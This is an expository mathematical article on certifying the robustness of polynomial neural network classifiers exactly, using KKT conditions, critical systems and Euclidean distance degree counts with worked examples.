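# Exact robustness certification of polynomial neural networks by KKT conditions and algebraic geometry

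## Polynomial classifiers and the distance to the decision boundary

A polynomial neural network uses only additions and multiplications, so each of its outputs is a polynomial in its inputs. Robustness certification means proving that a classifier gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. Polynomial networks allow an exact proof, at least in principle. Their prediction changes only where two output polynomials are equal, and the nearest such point to a given input solves a system of polynomial equations, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions of constrained optimisation.

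Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar applied metric algebraic geometry to this problem in February 2026, and revised and retitled their paper that April. Metric algebraic geometry is the study of distances and other measurements on the solution sets of polynomial equations. They count the candidates for the nearest point, compute all of them and take the closest.

### Scores, margins and certificates

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and computes k scores f₁(x), …, f_k(x), one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example for a test point ξ is an input close to ξ with a different prediction. In images, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A certificate of radius ε is a proof that no input within distance ε of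 ξ receives another class. A tie for first place counts as a failure, to simplify what follows.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie, and the robustness margin of ξ is the distance from ξ to the nearest point of that set. Certifying the radius ε amounts to showing that the margin exceeds ε. Suppose that class c leads at ξ, and let m(x) be the score of c minus the best score among its rivals. This function is continuous, and m(ξ) > 0. If c fails to lead at some x within distance ε of ξ, then m(x) ≤ 0, so m is zero at some point on the segment from ξ to x, where c ties for first place. That point lies on the boundary and is no further from ξ than x is, so the margin is at most ε. Conversely, if a boundary point lies within distance ε of ξ, then c does not lead alone there, whichever classes tie, so no certificate of radius ε exists.

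The argument relies only on continuity, and polynomials matter only for computing the margin. With two classes, the boundary is the set where B(x) = f₁(x) − f₂(x) equals zero. With more classes, one compares class c with each other class in turn.

### The network, layer by layer

Set z₀ = x. Hidden layer number ℓ multiplies the previous vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and raises every coordinate of the result to the power d:

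z_ℓ = (W_ℓ z_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ)^d, for ℓ = 1, …, s.

The output layer does not apply a power, so f(x) = W_{s+1} z_s + b_{s+1}. The network's activation is t ↦ t^d, and d is the activation degree. For a network with one hidden layer, the triple (n, h, k) gives the number of inputs, the width of the hidden layer and the number of classes.

The first matrix and bias produce polynomials of degree 1 in x, and the power turns them into polynomials of degree d. The second matrix and bias only rescale and add these, which cannot raise the degree, and the second power raises the degree to d². After s hidden layers, the scores have total degree D = d^s, unless the leading terms cancel. For example, the degree is 9 for two hidden layers with cubes and 1,024 for ten hidden layers with squares.

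One small example from Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar will do for most of the ideas. It is a (2, 2, 2) network with d = 2, whose hidden units compute (x₁ + 2x₂)² and (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)². The output layer combines them into

f₁ = 2(x₁ + 2x₂)² + (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)² + 2,

f₂ = (x₁ + 2x₂)² + 2(3x₁ + x₂ + 1)² + 1.

Subtracting gives B = (x₁ + 2x₂)² − (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)² + 1. The first square expands to x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 4x₂², the second to 9x₁² + 6x₁x₂ + x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂ + 1. The constants cancel, and what remains is

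B = −8x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂² − 6x₁ − 2x₂.

The boundary B = 0 is a hyperbola through the origin, where both scores equal 3 and the margin is therefore zero. At the test point ξ = (0, 1), the scores are 14 and 13, so the first class leads by 1. This lead is a poor measure of the distance to the boundary. The prediction holds for a third of a unit straight down the x₂ axis, but only for about 0.112 to the right. The nearest boundary point is near (0.098, 0.963), so the margin is about 0.105. The prediction at ξ can therefore be certified for radius 0.10 but not for 0.11.

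### Where polynomial networks are in use

A general polynomial of degree 4 in the 3,072 numbers of a 32 × 32 colour image has about 3.7 trillion coefficients, far too many to train. The usual solution is to factorise, as Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Hadamard product in deep learning*. The network forms several linear functions of the input and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate (the Hadamard product). The number of parameters then grows linearly or quadratically with the degree, depending on how much the factors share. Composing N such layers of degree 2 gives total degree 2^N. Chrysos and colleagues add that practitioners often insert ordinary activation functions between the terms to stabilise training. The scores are then usually no longer polynomials.

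Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, removed these activations. Their basic block multiplies two linear functions of its input, which yields a quadratic. They also changed attention, the operation by which a network weighs parts of an image against one another. Standard attention turns similarities into weights with the softmax function, which takes exponentials and normalises them; their version replaces the exponential with a fourth power. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of images, their convolutional model with 26 million parameters reached 83.9% accuracy, against 83.0% for an activation-based model of about the same size. With attention, the activation-free model reached 84.3%, against 83.6% for the activation-based one. The activation-free models needed somewhat more computation per image in both comparisons. Their scores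 are not polynomials in the input, because Wang and colleagues kept normalisation steps that divide by quantities depending on the input. Attention with neither softmax nor normalisation is a polynomial map, of degree 3 in its simplest form.

Encryption is a more pressing reason to use polynomials. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. CKKS, the standard scheme for neural networks, supports addition, multiplication and array rotation, but not the common ReLU activation, max(0, t). *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers replace ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it on a fixed interval. Outside that interval, the polynomial grows without bound in magnitude. In the paper's attack on an image classifier, small perturbations exploited this and ruined the output for around 47% of the benign inputs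 tested. A robustness certificate for the original ReLU network therefore need not hold for its encrypted version, because the two networks compute different score functions.

Work on encrypted inference now extends to language models. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) applies CKKS to a model with eight billion parameters. CKKS allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before a slow refreshing step is needed, which favours activations of low degree. *AutoPoly-HE* (Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) searched automatically over degrees 2 to 6 for image classifiers and mostly selected degrees 2 to 4. For one network the search returned 0.2339t² + 1.1185t − 0.0533. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the activation first clips its input to a range, which is not a polynomial operation, and the paper's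 transformer models encrypt only the last step.

Using a low degree seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on standard benchmarks. *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) reports 89% on the ten-class image benchmark CIFAR-10 with degree 2 and 91% with degrees 4 and 8, compared with 91% for ReLU. On the hundred-class CIFAR-100, the polynomial networks range from 63% to 66%, and ReLU reaches 64%.

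The activations in these systems often have lower-order terms, as the quadratic above does, whereas the exact theory mostly assumes a pure power t^d. The degree count is the same either way. These systems also differ in size from the networks in the exact theory. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar tested their verifier on networks with eight inputs and six or ten hidden units.

### Solutions, hypersurfaces and the word "generic"

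The equation t² = a has two real solutions when a is positive and none when a is negative. Over the complex numbers, it has two solutions for every a except 0, where they merge. Only real solutions correspond to possible network inputs, but the number of complex solutions is far more stable. The number of solutions to expect is therefore known in advance for a method that follows all complex solutions and discards the non-real ones at the end.

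A hypersurface is the solution set of a single polynomial equation. In the plane it is normally a curve, and in space it is normally a surface, such as the sphere x₁² + x₂² + x₃² = 1. The decision boundary of a two-class polynomial network is a hypersurface in n-dimensional input space. This boundary may have no real points. If B were x₁² + x₂² + 1, for example, the network would assign every input to the first class, and every test point would have an infinite margin.

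At a singular point of the boundary, the gradient of B, the vector of its partial derivatives, is zero. For example, the curve x₁x₂ = 0 consists of two lines that cross at the origin. The origin is a singular point, and it is the only point on the curve without a well-defined perpendicular direction. Methods that look for the nearest boundary point by checking perpendicularity have to treat singular points separately.

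"Generic" means true for all parameter or input values outside an exceptional set, which has measure zero and is the solution set of polynomial equations. For example, two generic lines in the plane meet in exactly one point. The exceptions are parallel or identical lines, whose coefficients satisfy a polynomial equation. A random draw from a continuous distribution falls in the exceptional set with probability zero.

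Real networks do not always come from a random draw, though, and the example network shows how easily one can end up in the exceptional set. Make its two output biases equal. The constant 1 then disappears from the unexpanded form of B, leaving a difference of two squares, which factors:

B = (−2x₁ + x₂ − 1)(4x₁ + 3x₂ + 1).

The hyperbola has become two straight lines that cross at a singular point, (−0.4, 0.2). Leaving out the output biases to simplify the architecture causes this whatever the training data. A theorem about generic parameters therefore may not cover a particular trained network, and the user has to check whether it does.

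### Other ways to a certificate

Researchers had applied algebraic geometry to polynomial networks before 2026, but to questions other than robustness. In *Geometry of polynomial neural networks*, Kubjas, Li and Wiesmann (2024) used it to study which functions such networks can express and how complex they are to train. Work on robustness used optimisation instead, and there are three established approaches. The test point (0, 1) of the example network shows how they differ.

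Local search starts at the test point and moves towards inputs where the predicted class has a smaller lead. In the example, a straight line from (0, 1) in the direction of steepest descent meets the boundary at distance 0.1056. The margin is therefore at most 0.1056, but this does not rule out a closer boundary point.

A relaxation replaces the problem with an easier one whose optimum never overstates the robustness. Here one can bound the slope and curvature of B by their worst values in any direction, which shows that B is at least 1 − 8.94r − 8.09r² at distance r from the test point. This bound is positive for every r up to 0.102, so it certifies those radii but leaves the ones between 0.102 and the true margin of 0.105 undecided.

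Branch and bound divides the region around the test point into pieces, computes bounds on each and keeps dividing the pieces that the bounds leave undecided. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* to build what they describe as the first verifier for polynomial networks. They get upper bounds on the smallest lead from local search and lower bounds from a convex relaxation. They point out that local search alone is not enough, because the lead is not a convex function of the input and the search can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. Their verifier measures distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, so its radii are not directly comparable with Euclidean margins.

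## From the nearest adversarial point to a system of equations

For a network with two classes, the decision boundary is the set where B is zero. Let x* be the boundary point nearest to the test point ξ. The sphere centered at ξ that passes through x* has no boundary points inside it. If the boundary is smooth at x*, it is therefore tangent to the sphere there, and the line from ξ to x* meets it at a right angle. This condition can be written as an equation, which is polynomial when the network is polynomial.

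### The right angle at the nearest point

Let v be any direction tangent to the boundary at x*. Because the gradient ∇B(x*) is not zero, the boundary contains a curve that leaves x* in the direction v. After a short step h, the curve has reached x* + hv, up to an error of order h². The squared distance from ξ to that point is

‖x* − ξ‖² + 2h v·(x* − ξ) + terms of order h².

The dot product v·(x* − ξ) is zero exactly when the two vectors are perpendicular. If it were not zero, a small step forwards or backwards along the curve would reduce the distance, and x* would not be the nearest point. So x* − ξ is perpendicular to every tangent direction. The tangent directions at a smooth point of a hypersurface fill n − 1 of the n dimensions, which leaves a single perpendicular line, the line of the gradient. For some number λ, therefore,

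x* − ξ + λ∇B(x*) = 0.

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and it has the same sign as B at ξ. If B is positive at ξ, it falls to zero on the way to x*, so the gradient at x* points back towards ξ and λ is positive. The size of λ carries little information, since multiplying B by 10 divides λ by 10 and leaves x* where it was.

*The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety* (Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues, 2013) defines critical points for the solution set of any system of polynomial equations. A critical point is a smooth point x of the set at which ξ − x is perpendicular to all tangent directions. The nearest point is usually not the only critical point. A circle has two, the nearest and farthest points from ξ, which both lie on the line through ξ and the centre. The only exception is when ξ is the centre, in which case every point of the circle is critical.

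### The conditions for several classes

With k classes, a tie between the predicted class c and a rival j lies on the decision boundary only if no other class scores higher there. The nearest such tie solves a problem with inequalities in it:

minimise ½‖x − ξ‖² subject to f_c(x) = f_j(x) and f_i(x) ≤ f_c(x) for each of the other k − 2 classes i.

The factor ½ only removes a 2 from the derivatives. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions extend Lagrange's method to problems of this kind. William Karush stated them in a master's thesis in 1939, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, who published them in 1951, found them independently. Each inequality receives a multiplier μ_i of its own, and the conditions are:

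- stationarity: x − ξ + λ∇(f_c − f_j)(x) + Σ_i μ_i∇(f_i − f_c)(x) = 0
- equality: f_c(x) − f_j(x) = 0
- complementary slackness: μ_i(f_i(x) − f_c(x)) = 0 for each i
- feasibility: f_i(x) ≤ f_c(x) for each i
- sign: μ_i ≥ 0 for each i

Stationarity is the right-angle condition with extra terms for classes that join the tie. Complementary slackness removes the terms for all other classes. If f_i is strictly below f_c at x, small movements cannot violate that inequality, so μ_i must be zero. The sign condition requires μ_i ≥ 0 because an inequality blocks movement in only one direction. If μ_i were negative (and the gradients of the tied constraints independent), we could move closer to ξ while lowering the score of class i relative to c, which the inequality permits.

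Stationarity is a vector equation, so it gives n scalar equations. The equality constraint adds one and complementary slackness adds k − 2, for a total of n + k − 1. The unknowns are the n coordinates of x, the multiplier λ and the k − 2 multipliers μ_i, so there are also n + k − 1 of them. One checks feasibility and the signs of the μ_i after solving the system. For a ten-class classifier of 28 × 28 greyscale images, there are 793 equations for each of the nine rival classes.

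Complementary slackness also multiplies the cases. Each of its equations holds either because μ_i = 0 or because there is a tie with class i, so each rival gives 2^(k−2) cases. With ten classes, that is 256 cases per rival and 2,304 across all nine rivals.

A linear classifier with two inputs illustrates the conditions. Let the scores be f₁ = 1, f₂ = x₁ and f₃ = 2x₁ − x₂, and let ξ be the origin, where class 1 scores 1 and the other two score 0. Classes 1 and 2 tie on the line x₁ = 1, whose nearest point to the origin is (1, 0). But class 3 scores 2 there, so classes 1 and 2 tie only for second place. The inequality f₃ ≤ f₁ restricts the line to x₂ ≥ 1, where the nearest point to the origin is the endpoint (1, 1). All three classes tie there. The distance is √2, about 1.414, and stationarity holds with λ = 3 and μ₃ = 1.

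### Why the inequalities are unnecessary

Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar prove in Proposition 2.1 that one can leave out all the inequalities and still get the right margin. Let γ be the true margin, the smallest distance from ξ to a tie for first place between c and some rival. Let γ̃ be the smallest distance from ξ to any tie between c and some rival, whatever the remaining classes score. They show that γ̃ = γ if c leads alone at ξ.

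Every point where c ties for first place is a point where c ties with another class, so γ̃ ≤ γ. If c never ties with another class, both distances are infinite. Otherwise, let x* be a point at distance γ̃ where c ties with a class j. If no class scores above c at x*, then c ties for first place there, so γ ≤ γ̃ and the two distances are equal.

Suppose instead that some third class ℓ scores above c at x*. The difference f_c − f_ℓ is continuous. It is positive at ξ, where c alone has the highest score, and negative at x*, so it is zero at some point z strictly between them on the segment. At z, class c ties with ℓ, and z is closer to ξ than x* is. This contradicts the choice of x* as the closest point where c ties with any other class, so no such ℓ exists, which completes the proof.

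Geometrically, the region where c leads is the overlap of k − 1 larger regions, one for each rival, in which c beats that rival. A path that leaves the overlap has to leave at least one of the larger regions, so the distance to the nearest exit is the smallest of the k − 1 distances to their boundaries. A corner of the overlap, where several classes tie, is normally not the nearest exit, because one of the adjoining sides is closer.

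The proposition holds for the minimum over all rivals but not for each rival separately, as the linear classifier shows. There, adding the inequality raises the distance to a tie between classes 1 and 2 from 1 to 1.414. The margin is unaffected because the tie between classes 1 and 3 is closer. Its nearest point to the origin is (0.4, −0.2), at a distance of 1/√5, about 0.447, where class 2 scores only 0.4. Finding how far an input must move before the network predicts class 2 in particular therefore still requires the inequalities, because without them the answer is only a lower bound.

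The proof also assumes that c alone has the highest score at ξ. If another class ties with c for first place there, ξ is already on the boundary and the margin is zero. A more likely mistake is to set c to the input's correct label when the network predicts a different class. In the linear example, suppose that the correct label at the origin is class 2. Classes 2 and 3 tie there with a score of 0, so the calculation with c = 2 returns a distance of zero, although the network's prediction, class 1, holds up to a distance of 0.447. In other examples, the same mistake overstates the margin.

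### The critical system

What remains for each rival j is a problem with one constraint. Writing B for f_c − f_j, its conditions are

x − ξ + λ∇B(x) = 0 and B(x) = 0.

These n + 1 polynomial equations in the n + 1 unknowns (x, λ) form the critical system. We solve it once for each of the k − 1 rival classes and keep the smallest distance. For the ten-class image classifier, this reduces the 2,304 combinations to nine systems of 785 equations each.

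A nearest point is guaranteed to satisfy the KKT conditions only under a regularity assumption, usually that the gradients of all constraints that hold with equality are linearly independent at that point. With a single constraint, this assumption also simplifies: ∇B must be nonzero at the nearest point, which means that the point is smooth.

For a network with one hidden layer, the equations are easy to write down. If w_i and b_i are the weights and bias of hidden unit i, then

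B(x) = Σ_i α_i(w_i·x + b_i)^d + β,

where α_i is the difference between the two output weights of that unit and β the difference between the two output biases. The gradient is

∇B(x) = d Σ_i α_i(w_i·x + b_i)^(d−1) w_i.

Its entries have degree d − 1 in x, and multiplying by λ gives the stationarity equations degree d, the same as B. In a deeper network, the same count gives n + 1 equations of degree D. The formula also shows that x* − ξ is a linear combination of the weight vectors w_i, so the smallest change that alters the prediction has no component in any direction that does not affect the first layer's output.

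Inputs measured in different units may need a distance that weights coordinates differently. *Euclidean Distance Degrees in Macaulay2* (2026), which describes a software package for counting critical points, covers both the ordinary squared distance and the weighted version Σ_i ω_i(x_i − ξ_i)² with positive weights ω_i. The weights only multiply each x_i − ξ_i in the critical system by ω_i, so the system stays polynomial and the same size.

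One can also avoid λ altogether. Two vectors are parallel when all their 2 × 2 determinants vanish, so stationarity can take the form

(x_i − ξ_i) ∂B/∂x_j − (x_j − ξ_j) ∂B/∂x_i = 0 for every pair i < j.

With two inputs, the determinant condition is a single equation, which makes it an attractive choice. With eight inputs, the size that Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar tested, it becomes 28 equations, plus B = 0, for eight unknowns. The version with λ has nine equations for nine unknowns. The determinants also vanish at every singular point of the boundary, wherever ξ is, because the gradient is zero there. Draisma and colleagues remove these false solutions by an algebraic step called saturation. The version with λ does not produce them, because where ∇B = 0 its first equation reduces to x = ξ, which fails unless ξ is itself the singular point. For the same reason, its solutions do not include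 the nearest point if that point is singular.

### Four critical points for one test point

In the small (2, 2, 2) network with the hyperbola as its boundary, the two scores at ξ = (−3, 0) are 84 and 138, so the second class leads by 54 and B(ξ) = −54. With two classes, there is just one critical system, and its last equation is B = 0:

x₁ + 3 + λ(−16x₁ − 2x₂ − 6) = 0,

x₂ + λ(−2x₁ + 6x₂ − 2) = 0,

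−8x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂² − 6x₁ − 2x₂ = 0.

These three equations reduce to one equation in one unknown if one first describes the points of the hyperbola by a single number. The gradient of B vanishes at (−0.4, 0.2), the centre of the hyperbola, where B equals 1. Measuring from the centre, with y₁ = x₁ + 0.4 and y₂ = x₂ − 0.2, removes the linear terms, and the quadratic part factors:

B = 1 − (4y₁ + 3y₂)(2y₁ − y₂).

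On the boundary, the two factors multiply to 1. Call the first factor t. The second is then 1/t, and solving the two linear equations 4y₁ + 3y₂ = t and 2y₁ − y₂ = 1/t gives

y₁ = (t + 3/t)/10, y₂ = (t − 2/t)/5.

The nonzero values of t correspond one-to-one with the points of the boundary. Negative values give the branch of the hyperbola on the same side as ξ, and positive values give the other branch.

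In the new coordinates, the test point is (−2.6, −0.2). Its squared distance to the boundary point with parameter t is

S(t) = (t + 3/t + 26)²/100 + (2t − 4/t + 2)²/100,

which expands to

S(t) = (5t² + 60t + 670 + 140/t + 25/t²)/100.

At a critical point, S has derivative zero. Differentiating and multiplying by 10t³ leaves

t⁴ + 6t³ − 14t − 5 = 0.

Draisma and colleagues describe this shortcut for any solution set parametrised by rational functions. They caution that a parametrisation that passes through each point several times counts each critical point several times, and that parameter values where its derivatives are all zero can appear as false solutions. Neither happens here, since each boundary point corresponds to a single t and the derivatives of y₁ and y₂ are never both zero, even for complex t.

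The left-hand side of the quartic equals 79 at t = −6, −60 at −5, −9 at −2, 4 at −1, −5 at 0, −12 at 1 and 31 at 2. It therefore changes sign between −6 and −5, between −2 and −1, between −1 and 0, and between 1 and 2. A quartic has at most four roots, so these intervals account for all of them, and whole-number arithmetic is enough to prove that none is missing. Numerically, the four critical points are:

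| t | Boundary point (x₁, x₂) | Distance from ξ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.579 | (−1.012, −0.844) | 2.160 | −0.167 |
| −1.559 | (−0.748, 0.145) | 2.256 | −0.396 |
| −0.379 | (−1.229, 1.180) | 2.128 | −0.157 |
| 1.517 | (−0.051, 0.240) | 2.959 | 0.520 |

The margin at (−3, 0) is therefore 2.1275 to four decimal places, so the prediction there can be certified for radius 2.12 but not for 2.13. The nearest point can be checked against the original equations. The step from ξ to it is (1.771, 1.180), the gradient of B there is (11.312, 7.537), and the step is 0.1565 times the gradient in both coordinates.

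Along the branch on the side of ξ, the distance from ξ falls to 2.160, rises to 2.256, falls again to 2.128 and then grows without limit. The point at 2.256 is a local maximum along the boundary, so a search that starts on the wrong side of it can stop at 2.160 instead of reaching 2.128. The fourth point is the nearest one on the far branch. Its multiplier has the opposite sign to the others, which rules it out as the nearest boundary point. B is negative at ξ and must rise to zero at the nearest boundary point, which requires a negative λ. But B is falling where the segment from ξ reaches the fourth point, because the segment has already crossed the near branch into the region of the first class and there re-enters the region of the second.

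### From the solutions to the margin

All four solutions at (−3, 0) are real, so we discard only those that lie further away. At the test point (0, 1), the same calculation leads to t⁴ − 4t³ − 4t − 5 = 0, which has two real roots, near 4.282 and −0.750, and a complex pair near 0.234 ± 1.226i, which we also discard. The real roots give boundary points at distances 0.105 and 0.969, and the smaller distance is the margin found earlier.

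The complex pair corresponds to no input, and one has to discard it before comparing distances because the squared-distance formula does not measure distance at complex points. For this pair, it gives 0.445 ∓ 0.836i. Draisma and colleagues note that the formula can even give zero at a complex point different from ξ. A program that ranked all the solutions by the formula's value could then report a margin of zero for a safe input.

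Sturmfels (2021) states in *Beyond Linear Algebra* that for random data there are finitely many complex critical points, and that the nearest point is one of them if it is nonsingular. *A Morse theoretic approach to non-isolated singularities and applications to optimization* (2020) makes the corresponding statement for real solution sets that are smooth and compact (closed and bounded).

Many decision boundaries, such as hyperbolas, are unbounded, but they still have a point nearest to ξ. If we draw a closed ball around ξ that just reaches some boundary point, every point outside the ball is farther from ξ than that point. The part of the boundary inside the ball is closed and bounded, so it contains a boundary point nearest to ξ.

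If the boundary is smooth, this nearest point satisfies the critical system with a real λ, so it is among the real solutions. Every real solution lies on the boundary, because B = 0 is one of the equations, so none is closer than the nearest point. The smallest distance from the test point to a real solution therefore equals the margin. If the system has no real solutions, a smooth boundary must be empty. For the earlier example of an empty boundary, B = x₁² + x₂² + 1, the critical system at any test point other than the origin has two solutions, both imaginary.

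With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to each rival class. Some solutions will be ties for second or third place, but there is no need to identify them because, by the proposition, the smallest distance over all rivals is attained at a tie for first place.

An incomplete list of solutions, however, can lead to a false certificate, because leaving out a candidate can raise the minimum but never lower it. At (−3, 0), a solver that missed the root near −0.379 would report a margin of 2.160 and certify the radius 2.15, although there is an adversarial point at distance 2.128.

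## The Euclidean distance degree: how many solutions there are

To tell whether a list of critical points is complete, we need to know how many there should be. The example network's hyperbola has four, counting complex ones, for both test points used so far and for almost every other test point. This number is the hyperbola's Euclidean distance (ED) degree. Draisma and colleagues define the ED degree of any solution set of polynomial equations as the number of complex critical points of the squared distance to a generic test point, excluding singular points.

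### What the number counts

The number of real critical points depends on the test point. Draisma and colleagues illustrate this with the cardioid, a heart-shaped curve of degree 4 whose ED degree is 3. A second, smaller cardioid lies inside it. All three critical points are real if the test point is outside the smaller cardioid, but only one is real if the test point is inside it. In that case, the real critical point is the farthest point on the curve, and the nearest point is the cusp, which the ED degree does not count because it is singular.

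The number of complex critical points stays the same as the test point moves, except on a set of measure zero. On that set, critical points can merge, or there can be infinitely many, as when the test point is the centre of a circle. The ED degree bounds the number of isolated complex critical points for every test point. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) states this bound for all complex critical points, but the circle is a counterexample.

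The degree of the boundary B is the number of complex points in which a generic line meets it. This can be smaller than, equal to, or larger than the ED degree. A circle has degree 2 and ED degree 2, a hyperbola has degree 2 and ED degree 4, and the cardioid has degree 4 and ED degree 3.

Bézout's theorem bounds the number of isolated solutions of a polynomial system by the product of the degrees of its equations. The critical system of a shallow network has n + 1 equations of degree d, so the bound is d^(n+1). For the hyperbola this gives 8, twice the true number. The bound is too high because it depends only on the degrees of the equations, and not on their special form, in which λ occurs only to the first power. The surplus corresponds to solutions at infinity, so if a solver follows eight paths for the hyperbola, four of them will diverge.

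Draisma and colleagues give a sharper bound. For a single polynomial of degree d in n variables, the ED degree is at most

d · (1 + (d−1) + (d−1)² + … + (d−1)^(n−1)),

and a polynomial with generic coefficients attains it. The boundary of a network is not such a polynomial, because a few weights determine all its coefficients. One has to prove separately that it attains the bound, and some architectures do not.

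### Networks with one hidden layer

For an architecture (n, h, k) with activation degree d and generic parameters, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the boundary between any two classes has ED degree

d · Σ (d−1)^i, with i running from 0 to m − 1, where m = min(n, h).

This is the general bound with m in place of n. Suppose first that h is at least n. The proof needs one network whose count is easy to find, and a suitable choice is a network in which n hidden units each read a single input:

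B(x) = α₁x₁^d + … + α_n x_n^d + β.

The zero set of this polynomial is a scaled Fermat hypersurface, named after the equation in Fermat's last theorem. Its critical system almost falls apart into separate equations,

x_i − ξ_i + dλα_i x_i^(d−1) = 0 for each i, and B(x) = 0.

For cubes (d = 3) and a fixed λ ≠ 0, each of the first n equations is a quadratic in one unknown with two roots, so together they have 2^n solutions x. We define P(λ) as the product of the values of B at these points. P is a rational function of λ because it does not depend on the order of the roots, and it is zero exactly when one of the points lies on the boundary. The zeros of P therefore correspond to the critical points. A rational function has as many zeros as poles once λ = ∞ is included, so we can count the zeros by counting the poles.

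As λ goes to infinity, all the roots approach 0 and P approaches a power of β, so P has neither a zero nor a pole at infinity. As λ approaches 0, one root of each quadratic approaches ξ_i and the other grows like −1/(3α_iλ). B grows like 1/λ³ at every point with at least one coordinate of the second kind, which includes all of the 2^n points except one. So P has a pole of order 3(2^n − 1) at λ = 0 and no other poles, and there are 3(2^n − 1) critical points. This agrees with the formula, because 1 + 2 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1.

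The same argument works for higher powers. Each equation has d − 1 roots, of which d − 2 go to infinity as λ → 0, and B grows like λ^(−d/(d−2)) at (d−1)^n − 1 points. Multiplying d/(d−2) by the number of these points gives d((d−1)^n − 1)/(d−2), which is the sum in the formula.

The argument assumes that the fastest-growing terms of B do not cancel. They cancel when the squares of the coordinates that grow without bound sum to zero, to leading order. This cannot happen with cubes and real weights, but it can with fourth powers. For example, the boundary x₁⁴ − x₂⁴ = 1, from a network whose two hidden units have opposite weights in B, has 14 critical points instead of 16. Lee (2014), in *The Euclidean Distance Degree of Fermat Hypersurfaces*, determines when such losses occur. The cone x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵ = 0, for instance, has ED degree 23, below the bound of 25 for cones of this kind. Lee also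 proves that generic scaling factors restore the full count.

The solution count for this special network is also the count for a generic one. If the critical system has N distinct solutions and none is a multiple root, a small change in the weights moves the solutions slightly but removes none. Some nearby networks are generic, and all generic networks of one architecture have the same count, so that count is at least N. Here N equals the general upper bound, so the generic count is exactly N.

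Alexandr and colleagues use this argument for deep networks. For shallow networks, they instead identify the boundary of a generic network with a scaled Fermat hypersurface, which is not quite right. When there are more hidden units than inputs, B has more powers than a Fermat polynomial. When the numbers are equal, a change of coordinates turns B into a Fermat polynomial, but it is usually not a rotation, so it distorts the distances that the ED degree depends on. The result still holds because their proof for deep networks also covers networks with one hidden layer.

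When h is smaller than n, the h weight vectors span only an h-dimensional subspace of the input space. We can rotate the coordinates so that the first h axes span this subspace. Rotation preserves distances, and B no longer depends on the other n − h coordinates, so the boundary is a cylinder over a hypersurface in h dimensions. At a critical point, each of the other coordinates must equal that of the test point, so the count is the same as for a network with h inputs and h hidden units. For example, a cubic network with architecture (3, 2, 2) has ED degree 9, the number for two inputs, rather than 21, the number for three.

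### How fast the count grows

For a hidden layer at least as wide as the input, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Inputs n | ED degree, d = 2 | ED degree, d = 3 | Bézout bound, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 21 | 81 |
| 4 | 8 | 45 | 243 |
| 8 | 16 | 765 | 19,683 |
| 784 | 1,568 | about 3 × 10^236 | about 3 × 10^374 |

The last row corresponds to a 28 × 28 greyscale image. No computer could list 10^236 solutions, so we cannot compute all the critical points of a wide cubic network on such images. The same network with squares instead of cubes has only 1,568 critical points per rival class.

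When d = 2, every term (d−1)^i equals 1, so the sum is m and the count is 2m. The Fermat example shows why squares are different. For a given λ, each stationarity equation is now linear and has a single root, x_i = ξ_i/(1 + 2α_iλ), so there is one point to follow instead of 2^n. The value of B at that point has poles only at the n values λ = −1/(2α_i), each of order 2, so it has 2n zeros. The result also covers quadratic activations with lower-order terms, such as the one that the *AutoPoly-HE* search found for encrypted inference. Completing the square turns at² + bt + c into a shifted square plus a constant, and the network's biases absorb the shift and the constant.

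By Alexandr and colleagues' formula, the ED degree grows exponentially only when the input dimension and the width increase together and the activation degree is at least 3. With a quadratic activation, the growth is linear. A cubic network with eight inputs has ED degree 765 whether its hidden layer has 8 units or 8,000, and a cubic network with six hidden units has ED degree 189 for six or more inputs. The formula therefore does not support their comment that exact verification becomes exponentially harder when either the width or the number of inputs grows while the other stays fixed.

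A large input dimension is not an obstacle by itself if the first layer is narrow. A cubic classifier with 784 inputs and ten hidden units has ED degree 3,069. Each rival class has its own critical system, so a ten-class version has 27,621 critical points, which may still be feasible to compute. With 20 hidden units, there are more than three million critical points per rival class.

All these figures are for generic parameters, which excludes networks without output biases, where β is zero. If such a network has no more hidden units than inputs, B is a sum of pure powers that all vanish at a common point, and the boundary is a cone with its tip at that point. The last term of the sum in the ED degree formula then drops out, so for a cubic network with eight inputs and six hidden units, the ED degree falls from 189 to 93. This makes the system smaller, but the tip is a singular point and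 needs a separate check. For quadratic networks, one can describe the exceptions completely.

### Deep networks

With s hidden layers the boundary has total degree D = d^s. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, the generic ED degree is

D · Σ (D−1)^i, with i from 0 to n − 1.

The proof by Alexandr and colleagues again relies on a single example. Each hidden layer raises its n inputs to the power d without mixing them. After s layers, the network has computed x₁^D, …, x_n^D, and the output layer combines these into a scaled Fermat polynomial of degree D. This polynomial attains the upper bound for degree D, so generic networks attain it as well.

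Square activations therefore keep the number of critical points low only when the network has a single layer of them. A network with eight inputs and one wide layer of squares has 16 critical points. Adding a second wide layer raises the degree D from 2 to 4 and the number of critical points to 13,120.

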